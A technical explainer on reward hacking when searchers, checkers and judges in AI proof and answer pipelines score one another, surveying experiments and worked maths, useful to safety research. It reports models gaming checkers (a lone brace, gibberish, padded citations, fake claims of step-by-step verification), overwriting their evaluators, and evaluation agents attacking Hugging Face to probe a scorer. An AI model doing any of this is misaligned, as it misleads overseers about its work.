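# Avoiding reward hacking when a model is trained to judge its own search and checking pipeline

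## The parts of a search-and-check pipeline and what each is rewarded for

Some AI systems work on hard problems in stages. One model proposes solutions, another looks for mistakes in them, and a judge decides what to accept. The judge may be a separate model or the same model under a different prompt. Developers often train these parts by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical score for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. The scores often come from another part of the same system. A part can then raise its score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring without improving its work, which researchers call reward hacking. How easily a part can do this depends on which other part scores it.

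In a system that writes mathematical proofs, for example, the searcher receives a problem and writes a proof. The checker reads the proof and lists possible errors. The judge reads the proof and the list, then gives a score of 1 if the proof is sound and 0 if it is not. Suppose the problem is to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n. A sound proof factors the expression into n(n + 1) and uses the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. An unsound proof works out only the first ten cases. The checker should report that ten cases don't prove the claim for every n, and the judge should give that proof 0.

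*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline close to this one for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A solver writes a proof, and a verifier writes a bug report that classifies each problem it finds as a critical error or a gap in justification. An optional step removes complaints found to be mistaken. The solver then revises the proof, and the loop repeats. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes all five verifier runs. Huang and Yang did no training and instead prompted one existing commercial model to perform every role. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used reinforcement learning to train the parts of a similar system.

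### What papers call the parts

Papers use several names for each part, often inconsistently. The searcher may be called the generator, the solver, the prover or the policy (reinforcement learning's general word for the model being trained). "Prover" is the term used in work on prover-verifier games, which train a model to give answers that a verifier can check. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the verifier in those games is trained against ground-truth labels.

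"Verifier" is the most confusing term because papers use it for different parts of the pipeline. Huang and Yang's verifier lists faults, so it is a checker. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a verifier is any function that scores a question and its answer together, which makes it a judge. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define a verifier that answers yes or no and names the first faulty step, so it does both jobs. The verifier in *RL Tango* (2025) also does both, since it marks each step of a solution and then gives an overall verdict. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Search, Verify and Feedback*, use the word even more broadly, to include calculators and code interpreters.

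A critic is usually a checker instructed to argue against the searcher. It has this role in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), where a generator and a critic try to convince a weaker judge. The critic in *MADA-RL* (2026) is closer to a second searcher, because it reads the generators' answers and then answers the question itself. Since papers use these words differently, a reader has to check what each component reads and outputs.

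### How a score changes a model

OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of teaching material, gives the core of the method: raise the probability of actions that lead to a higher return and lower the probability of actions that lead to a lower one. Many reasoning models train with a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic scoring, set out how it works. The model produces G answers to the same question, a scorer gives each answer a reward r, and the update weights each answer by its advantage A:

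$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. Suppose the searcher writes four proofs that n² + n is even, one sound and three unsound, and the judge correctly scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the sound proof gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If the judge mistakenly gives the unsound ten-case proof a 1 as well, the advantages become +1 for those two proofs and −1 for the other two. Training then reinforces the ten-case proof as strongly as the sound one, and reinforces the sound one less than before. If the judge gives all four proofs a 1, every advantage is zero and the searcher learns nothing from the question.

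The judge's mistake here is a false accept, which means passing a wrong candidate as correct. The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct candidate, is a false reject. Scorers differ greatly in which mistake they tend to make. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where a language model verifier had a false-accept rate of 33.6% and a false-reject rate of 16.2%. A rule-based checker on the same problems made no false accepts but rejected 10.4% of the correct answers.

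Measuring such rates requires a ground truth, which is a record of correctness that no component in training can influence, such as a reference answer or an expert's mark. The ground truth depends on what the designer counts as correct. The statement about n² + n is true, so a scorer that checked only the conclusion would pass the ten-case proof along with the sound one. More generally, Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false accept if the designer cares about the reasoning.

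*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It distinguishes the proxy reward used in training from the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is so strict that, over the set of all randomized policies, a proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward can meet it only if one of the two rewards is constant.

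A real training run starts from one model and reaches only some of those policies, so the theorem does not establish whether a given judge is good enough. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to practice. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on a starting policy's behaviour, and hacking as optimization that breaks this correlation and leaves the model worse than it was at the start. In the proof system, the proxy is the judge's score and the true reward is whether the proof is sound. A judge may be right about nearly every proof the searcher writes on the first day of training, but that accuracy may not hold for the proofs it writes later.

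Developers can respond to this drift in two ways. They can freeze the judge, keeping its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed while the searcher trains against it. Or they can co-train the two, updating both in the same run so that each trains against the other's latest outputs. *RL Tango* favours co-training, arguing that a fixed verifier limits how far the generator can improve and becomes open to hacking once the generator's outputs move away from the kind the verifier was trained on. But co-training makes scores harder to interpret because the judge is changing too. A rising score can mean better proofs or a more lenient judge, and developers need ground truth to distinguish them.

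### Who scores whom

The table applies four ways of assigning rewards to the proof system.

| Arrangement | Searcher's reward | Checker's reward | Judge's reward | Where a false score could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth scores every part | Expert's mark for the proof | Expert's review of the errors it lists | Closeness to the expert's mark | Wrong or incomplete labels |
| A frozen judge scores the searcher | Judge's score | None | None | Unsound proofs that the judge accepts |
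| Agreement with the checker scores the judge | Any source | None | Match with the checker's findings | Errors by the checker, which the judge earns reward for copying |
| All parts share one score | Judge's score | Judge's score | Judge's score | The judge's own leniency, which raises every reward at once |

Ground-truth labels give a judge the cleanest reward and are the usual choice where they exist. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant method, in which the judge compares two answers and receives 1 if its verdict matches the gold label and 0 otherwise. This makes false scores less likely but doesn't rule them out. Gupta and Joshi list four places where errors enter a training loop: the reference labels, the software that extracts an answer from the text, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model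 in training alter its own scorer. By their count, wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step marks on mathematical reasoning.

The baseline in Kenton and colleagues' experiments uses a frozen judge. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. The reward is the fraction of favourable votes. Kenton and colleagues kept the reference answers out of this training and used them only to measure how far the judge's votes drifted from the truth.

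Scoring a judge by agreement with another model is common too, though the other model is often a stronger judge and not a checker that lists faults. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had the model gpt-oss-120b score answers from 0 to 9 and treated those scores as the gold standard for smaller judges. If the gold standard gives s and the small judge gives ŝ, the small judge's reward is

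$$r = \frac{81 - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. A judge that gives 7 where gpt-oss-120b gives 9 receives about 0.95. Suppose, though, that the 9 was a mistake and the answer deserved a 2. A judge that gives the deserved 2 receives about 0.40, and one that repeats the mistaken 9 receives the full 1. The formula has no term for whether gpt-oss-120b was right.

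When the searcher, the checker and the judge are all rewarded with the judge's score, a score of 1 for the ten-case proof raises the reward of all three. Training can then converge on worthless proofs with high scores.

Real systems mix these arrangements. In *RL Tango*, the generator receives a reward from the answer key plus a smaller reward for each step the verifier marks as correct. The verifier is rewarded for matching the answer key. A false score can reach the generator only through the step marks.

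### What two components can share

Two components can share things other than a reward, and papers that describe a system as "joint" or "separate" often don't specify what is shared or separate.

The searcher and the judge share a reward when the same score is used to update both. They share weights when one model plays both roles under different prompts, so any update to the searcher also changes the judge. They share training data when the judge learns from the searcher's own proofs rather than from proofs by other models or people. They may also see some of each other's text. The judge might read only the finished proof or also the searcher's private working, and the searcher may see the judge's list of errors.

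These choices are largely independent. Kenton and colleagues use one set of weights for the generator and the critic but give them opposed rewards, so if the generator receives r, the critic receives 1 − r. Each role's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) is hidden from the other role and the judge. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains one model as both generator and verifier, and the verifier learns by comparing pairs of the model's current solutions. *RL Tango* uses two models with separate weights and trains each in turn for a number of steps, with the verifier always working on the generator's latest solutions. Liu and colleagues separate the roles further by training their judges on answers from a pool of other models and by giving the models that later train against those judges instructions that the judges never saw in training.

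Singh and colleagues want the generator and verifier to share data, so that the verifier trains on the generator's current output, which is the kind it will check in use. They also cite evidence against relying on a model to judge its own work, since models tend to rate their own samples favourably even when the samples are wrong. Balcan and colleagues describe a problem that can arise without any training when the system sees the verifier's feedback. If the verifier reports that step five is faulty, the system can replace that step and retry until something passes. A low error rate on ordinary proofs doesn't guarantee that the verifier will correctly judge a proof produced by many retries, partly because the retries may look nothing like the proofs it was trained on.

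### Why anyone trains a judge

These problems arise because many tasks have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues note that one would simply train on ground-truth labels where they exist. Their examples of tasks without labels include summaries of long documents, open-ended research and questions that depend on value judgments. People could grade such work, but Guan and colleagues point out that human feedback is too slow and expensive to cover every output that a model samples during training. In mathematics, many proof problems have no final number to compare, and open problems have no known solution, so Shao and colleagues concluded that a model would have to learn to find faults in proofs without a reference solution.

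The other reason is that a search can find a correct answer that the system then fails to select. A model that fails at a problem on most attempts may still succeed on one in twenty, so a system that makes a hundred attempts will almost certainly produce a correct answer, but it can submit only one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it. The first probability can be much higher than the second. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, makes many attempts at problems from the MATH benchmark, at least one attempt is correct for 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote among the attempts stays near 43%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* calls the difference between these two kinds of figure the generation-verification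 gap.

Iyengar also derives how far extra attempts can help. Let p be the chance that one attempt is correct, τ the chance that the judge accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system submits a random choice among the accepted attempts, its success rate after N attempts is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right), \qquad a = \tau p, \quad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

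Suppose one attempt in ten at a problem is correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. One attempt gives a success rate of 9%, ten give 43%, and a hundred give 50%, which is the limit. A hundred attempts almost surely include a correct answer, but half of the answers the judge accepts are wrong. If the false-accept rate falls from 10% to 1%, the limit rises to 91%. Once the success rate is near its limit, improving the judge helps far more than making more attempts.

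Huang and Yang's Olympiad result shows how much careful checking might help. Their pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three commercial models. In a separate evaluation by MathArena, the same models scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when each wrote 32 solutions to every problem and selected the one it judged best. The pipeline also revises its proofs and runs many more steps, so checking cannot account for the whole difference.

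Extra search can make a poor judge's scores more misleading. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model judge picked the best of several programs for each coding problem, and hidden unit tests then checked its picks. With one candidate per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. With sixteen candidates, the excess grew to 0.588, while the share of picks that passed the tests barely moved, from 0.27 to 0.29. The experiment involved no training; selecting the candidates the judge rated highest was enough to widen the gap.

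## How a searcher learns to exploit a fixed checker

A frozen checker's accuracy can fall during training because a searcher rewarded for passing produces more of whatever passes, including wrong outputs that the checker overrates. The checker's mistakes are never corrected, so the searcher has the whole run to find them.

### A worked example

Suppose 30% of a searcher's outputs are correct, and the checker accepts them 95% of the time. Another 69% contain ordinary errors, and the checker accepts them 9% of the time. The remaining 1% are also wrong, but the checker always accepts them, perhaps because they include a claim that the author has verified every step.

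Out of 10,000 outputs, the checker accepts 2,850 correct ones, 621 with ordinary errors and 100 with the rare error, so about 80% of what it accepts is correct. Its verdict is right for 91% of all outputs. Catching every case of the rare error would raise that figure by only one percentage point, which a developer comparing accuracy scores would hardly notice.

Now let each output's reward be its chance of acceptance: 0.95, 0.09 or 1. A searcher receives roughly this reward when a judge votes several times and the reward is the share of favourable votes, as in Kenton and colleagues' frozen-judge baseline. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new probability π(y) of each output y with its starting probability π₀(y):

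$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, so β is the price of drift. At the best possible balance, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the total. That requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for every output, and rearranging gives a standard formula that Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use as their theoretical baseline:

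$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), so outputs with higher rewards gain share, and they gain more when β is small. In the example, the ratio of the rare error to the correct outputs becomes

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.30\,e^{0.95/\beta}} = \frac{1}{30}\,e^{0.05/\beta}$$

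The rare error and the correct outputs are equally common when 0.05/β equals the natural logarithm of 30, about 3.4, which puts β at about 0.015. At lower values of β, the error is more common.

| β | Correct | Ordinary errors | Rare error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 49.8% | 48.5% | 1.7% | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 94.8% | under 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.95 |
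| 0.02 | 71.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 16.8% | 0% | 83.2% | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 1.00 |

The checker is useful at first because correct outputs score far above ordinary errors. Mild optimization removes those errors, and the share of correct outputs peaks at about 95% when β is near 0.13. As β falls further, the only difference left to exploit is the 0.05 gap in score between a correct output and the rare error. The average reward keeps rising while the correct share collapses. Values of β this low are not unusual, since Li and colleagues note that training in practice often uses a small KL penalty or none.

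A less accurate checker can be safer. One that accepted 95% of correct outputs and 20% of errors of every kind would be right only 84.5% of the time, but it would score no error higher than a correct output. At a β of 0.1, more than 99.8% of the searcher's outputs would be correct, and lowering β further would only raise that share.

The example depends on a graded reward. If the checker gave each output a fixed verdict of 0 or 1, the formula would multiply the probability of every accepted output by the same factor. The searcher would produce more accepted outputs, but 80% of them would be correct at any β. Li and colleagues describe training at this optimum as a filter because it raises the share of accepted outputs without changing their relative probabilities. Real training updates shared weights and can move away from this optimum, as their experiments, described later, show.

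### Choosing the best of many attempts

Best-of-N selection, which submits the highest-scored of N outputs, does similar damage without training. Suppose the system runs the checker on each output often enough to measure that output's chance of acceptance. It then submits the rare error whenever the error appears among the N outputs, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. The system does best with ten outputs, when it submits a correct one 88% of the time. With 69 outputs it submits the rare error half the time, and with a hundred, 63% of the time.

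A system that runs the checker once per output and picks at random among the outputs that pass avoids this decline, and its success rate levels off at 80% by the formula in the previous section. Repeating the check helps up to a point. If an output must pass five times in a row, as in Huang and Yang's Olympiad pipeline, 96% of the surviving outputs are correct, because ordinary errors almost never pass five times. With a hundred passes required, only 15% are correct. Correct outputs occasionally fail a check while a rare kind of error always passes, so a strict enough test mostly removes correct outputs.

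Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that explains why small trials miss this. The accuracy a system can reach with an imperfect checker depends on how the checker behaves at its strictest setting, where it accepts almost no wrong outputs. Measurements with few samples can't predict that behaviour. In the example, testing selection from four outputs tells you almost nothing about selection from four hundred.

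### Why accuracy did not predict resistance to hacking

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested whether a more accurate checker makes a better training reward. They first built a fixed test of 8,000 model-written answers to problems from four mathematics collections. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people also labelled a sample of 200 answers, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

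Rule-based checkers use hand-written rules to compare an answer with the reference. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, often because the answer was in an unexpected form, such as 0.5π where the reference had 90°. They rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote them.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid checker, in which a small language model rechecks every answer that the rules reject. They tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an existing model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a version of it that they had fine-tuned for checking. On the answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall (the share of correct answers that the model accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62.

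They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each checker. At every saved checkpoint, they generated answers to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o mark them, so that they could compare its reward with the one used in training. With the rules alone, the best checkpoint averaged 55.1 over six mathematics benchmarks. Adding the original 1.5-billion-parameter model as a second checker raised the average to 58.3, and the two rewards stayed close together. With the fine-tuned checker, the best average was 58.1, but around iteration 450 the training reward jumped while the reward from GPT-4o did not. The searcher's benchmark accuracy then fell and training collapsed.

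The searcher had found two kinds of output that the fine-tuned checker passed: a single symbol, such as an opening brace, and long runs of meaningless text. Fixed test sets contain few such answers because capable models rarely write them when solving a problem. Another checker, general-verifier, scored far higher on the fixed test, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86, but the searcher trained with it did half a point worse than the one trained with the original model.

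Deliberate attacks on the checkers only partly predicted how the searcher would exploit them, because a weakness matters in training only if the searcher happens to produce outputs that trigger it. Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of fake answer for about 471 problems and measured how often each checker accepted them. Fine-tuning their checker raised the success rate of misleading opening sentences from 21.7% to 35.0% and lowered that of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%. Yet gibberish was one of the two hacks that the searcher learned against the fine-tuned checker, while the training run with the original checker showed no visible hacking.

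The checker's design also mattered in these tests. Fake explanations could mislead checkers that write out reasoning before their verdict. A claim to have checked the answer step by step fooled one such checker in 77.9% of cases. Two checkers called xVerify, which give a verdict without written reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of the fakes in the six kinds of attack that Huang and colleagues highlight. The tests covered only short answers with a reference to compare against. A checker that must judge a whole proof without a reference can go wrong in more ways.

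### Measuring the damage exactly

GPT-4o's marks in that study were themselves a model's judgments. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by using a task whose true reward a program can compute. The task is to explain the decisions of an access-control policy. Each policy takes ten features of a request, such as the tool involved and the user's authentication level, and allows or blocks the request. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision.

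The searcher, a model with 4 billion parameters, explains a decision by citing features. The exact reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers. Arunkumar and colleagues also built flawed checkers, including a sufficiency checker that tests only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. If two of ten features explain why a policy blocked a request, an explanation that cites all ten passes this check, just as one that cites only those two does.

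Before training, they measured each checker's selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations with known true rewards, counting each tie as half an error. This error matters for both best-of-N selection and training because both rank outputs against each other. They then trained the searcher against each checker for 150 steps, starting from a model with a true score of 0.731.

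| Checker used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 (two runs) |
| Language model that reads which features an explanation cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Rewards recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 (two runs) |
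| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Checks only whether the stated decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |

In the first run against the sufficiency checker, the checker's score for the searcher reached 0.940 on policies the searcher had not seen in training, while the true score fell to 0.667. The searcher had learned to pad its citations with irrelevant features. By the end of the two runs it cited an average of 7.5 and 8.6 features, and in one late example it cited eight when three were enough to settle the decision. Training against the recall-only checker, which also has no term for irrelevant features, produced padding too.

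The other failures had different causes. The checker that misread features at random lowered the true score almost as much as the sufficiency checker did, but it scored the searcher below its true level, so the reward was not inflated. The checker that assessed only the decision soon gave every output full marks, so the searcher learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

For the same amount of selection error reaching the updates, checkers that overrated explanations lowered the true score about 2.3 times as much as checkers that underrated them. A checker that overrates a bad output rewards the searcher for moving towards it, while one that underrates good outputs mostly wastes training signal. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this relation to 13 runs of one model on one task. In ten further runs with other software, models and settings, the sufficiency checker lowered the true score every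 time, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, well below the 0.218 they had measured originally, and none of the possible causes they tested accounted for the difference.

The searcher's starting ability also mattered. With a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the sufficiency checker did little harm when the model started at 0.672 but clear harm when extra preparation raised its starting point to 0.764. A checker that looks safe with a weak searcher may therefore fail with a stronger one.

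The language-model judge caused no measurable harm, though only one run tested it. Its selection error was low, and it tended to give scores that were too low. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which measured exploitation with a panel of reference models, also found that a stronger judge reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

### Which accepted errors spread

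Checkers can make many mistakes without a searcher learning to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of an output's content, from systematic ones, which depend on something in the output. In a simplified model, random errors scale the training signal by τ − f, where τ is the chance of accepting a correct output and f is the chance of accepting a wrong one. The signal still favors correct outputs as long as τ is larger than f. When experimenters reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained with clean rewards.

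For the worked example, τ − f is about 0.85, which would predict only slightly slower learning. The formula does not account for the danger that the searcher can learn to reproduce the content that triggers the rare error. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted such triggers on purpose. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The searcher never learned to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the searcher produced the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

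Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when accepted errors grow under a fixed checker that never rejects a correct output. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) Let p be the share of outputs that the checker accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. The share of all outputs that are correct is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, reward improves but correct outputs fall from 40% to 36%. In terms of rates of change, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

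$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}, \qquad \dot{p} > 0$$

where a dot marks the rate of change during training. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained from passing the checker more often.

Their second condition says when q grows in the first place. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which changing the model's weights raises the log-probability of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs fastest. Then q grows exactly when

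$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when the features that distinguish correct outputs from rejected ones are even more pronounced in accepted errors. For example, sound proofs may be better formatted than rejected ones, and unsound proofs that pass may be better formatted still, so rewarding good formatting favours the unsound proofs. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so once accepted errors are common, they add to their own growth.

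The share of accepted outputs that are wrong at the start can affect whether correctness keeps improving. In a small simulated task, correctness and reward both improved when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the checker rejects. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the experimenters supplied the hack, the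 result doesn't show how readily a model would find one itself.

The same analysis explains why monitoring the reward does not protect against hacking. If the checker gives identical verdicts in two situations, one where every accepted output is correct and one where some are wrong, training produces the same prompts, outputs, verdicts and gradients in both. An alarm computed from that record alone would therefore go off equally often in both. Detecting accepted errors requires outside knowledge of what is correct, which can be as simple as a person noticing that a lone brace is not an answer.

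In the digit task, a modest amount of such knowledge helped considerably. Moya and colleagues checked some accepted answers against the truth and adjusted each update to make the errors they found less likely. They removed any part of the adjustment that would have changed the overall acceptance rate, so that the probability taken from errors went to correct answers. When they checked every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct, and when they checked a random quarter, 95.2% were. Their guarantee has stricter conditions than the experiment, requiring that the checked answers cover every accepted error the model produces and that the correction be strong enough.

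### When many questions accept the same error

Moya and colleagues do not explain why one accepted error grows and another shrinks. Li and colleagues traced part of the difference to shared weights. A single model answers every question, so an update from one question changes its answers to others.

The model multiplies two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 questions, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. The checker accepts the right answer and one wrong answer to every question. In one condition each question has its own wrong answer, and in another all 64 share the same one. An ordinary audit would count the same number of accepted errors in both conditions, one per question.

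Suppose the checker accepts 17 for 3 × 4 but rejects 17 for every other question. Answering 17 to 3 × 4 earns a reward, which makes that answer more likely. When the model answers 17 to another question, it scores below average, and the update makes 17 less likely. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, that update also makes 17 less likely as an answer to 3 × 4. If the checker instead accepts 17 for every question, no update makes 17 less likely.

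Before training, 12.8% of the answers the model accepted were wrong, averaged over questions. When each question had its own error, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and 97.4% of all answers were correct. When all questions shared one error, the wrong share of accepted answers averaged 16.0% after training, and 84.0% of all answers were correct. That average varied considerably between runs, and one collapsed run raised it, so at this setting training failed to reduce the shared error but did not clearly increase it. With a learning rate three times as high, the wrong share of accepted answers rose by 60 percentage points when all questions shared the error, and it rose in all ten runs. In a control where each question had its own copy of the model, the number of questions sharing an error made almost no difference.

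Li and colleagues compared removing one error shared by all the questions with removing the same number of scattered errors. Fixing the shared error gave higher final accuracy than fixing the scattered ones, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one. Developers who can fix only some of a checker's errors would do better to start with those that recur across many different questions, such as accepting the lone brace in Huang and colleagues' study.

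A KL penalty can also hurt, because it holds accepted errors near their starting share. This is useful only if training would otherwise increase them. In the worked example, a large β keeps the rare error rare. But in the multiplication task with separate errors, ordinary training was already removing the errors. Raising β to 0.3 stopped their removal, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues suggest that this could reconcile earlier results on language models, though they have not tested the idea on one. Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete program tests inflated the training reward, but the amount of wrong code being rewarded did not grow over 800 steps, and held-out accuracy was unaffected. Each test suite in their study had its own gaps. In another study, 94.26% of a searcher's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which a language-model judge would accept for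 almost any question. The multiplication model has about 100,000 parameters and its errors are identical two-digit strings, so we can't tell from it how strong the effect is in a large model whose errors are only loosely similar.

### Fooling the checker and reaching the scoring system

In all of these experiments, the searcher fools the checker by submitting an output that gets the wrong verdict even though the scorer runs as intended. A searcher that can run programs or use a network may also be able to reach the scoring system itself. It might tamper with the system by altering the test files, the stored result or the program that calculates the reward, or it might look for information about the scorer that the task did not provide. Even a perfectly accurate checker offers no protection once the searcher can change what the checker runs on.

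Tampering can also produce a hack that works on every task, the kind that Li and colleagues found hardest to suppress. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models could overwrite their own evaluator. Early attempts sometimes failed and became less common, but the models later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest work earned little reward. In the most extreme case, a small model, Phi-4-mini, had a hack rate of 99.9%, while only 1.2% of its programs were correct.

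In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave METR, an outside research organization that evaluates AI systems, access to records of the agents' actions and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Because of a mistake in the evaluation, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warns that these AI readers were often unreliable. The incident took place in an evaluation, so it does not show that a training reward taught the agents to behave this way.

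Developers can address fooling by improving the checker or testing more of the outputs it accepts, but to prevent tampering they have to keep the scorer, its files and its records out of the searcher's reach. Gupta and Joshi cite a set of tool-use tasks where securing the graders cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task completion rate. Securing a grader doesn't change how it judges outputs, so it will still accept any wrong output it accepted before.

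## How a judge earns its reward without judging well

A judge can be trained to make fewer mistakes for a searcher to exploit, but training strengthens whatever earns the judge's reward, whether or not it is good judgment. For example, a judge rewarded for agreeing with a checker can earn more by repeating the checker's mistakes. If the reward depends only on correct verdicts, the judge can give false reasons for them without losing reward.

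### Learning the checker's mistakes

Suppose a judge receives a reward of 1 when its verdict on a proof matches the checker's and 0 when it doesn't. For each kind of proof that the judge can recognize, it earns the most by giving the verdict that the checker gives more often. If the checker errs at random on 30% of the proofs of every kind, the more common verdict is always the correct one. With enough data, the judge could become more accurate than the checker.

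Now suppose another checker is right about every proof except those that test a few cases and then claim the pattern continues. It always accepts these bad proofs, which make up 5% of the data. A judge that always gives the true verdict earns an average reward of 0.95, while one that accepts the bad proofs earns 1. Training with this checker therefore gives the judge a lasting mistake, even though the checker is 95% accurate, while training with the 70% accurate checker need not. Gupta and Joshi describe the same difference between random and systematic errors for searchers.

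*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) sets up a comparison that could measure this loss. A weak model learns from gold labels and then labels data for a stronger model, while a second copy of the stronger model learns from gold labels directly. The difference between the two strong models shows how much worse the weak labels are for training. A developer can run this comparison only on tasks with an answer key or expert marks.

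### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

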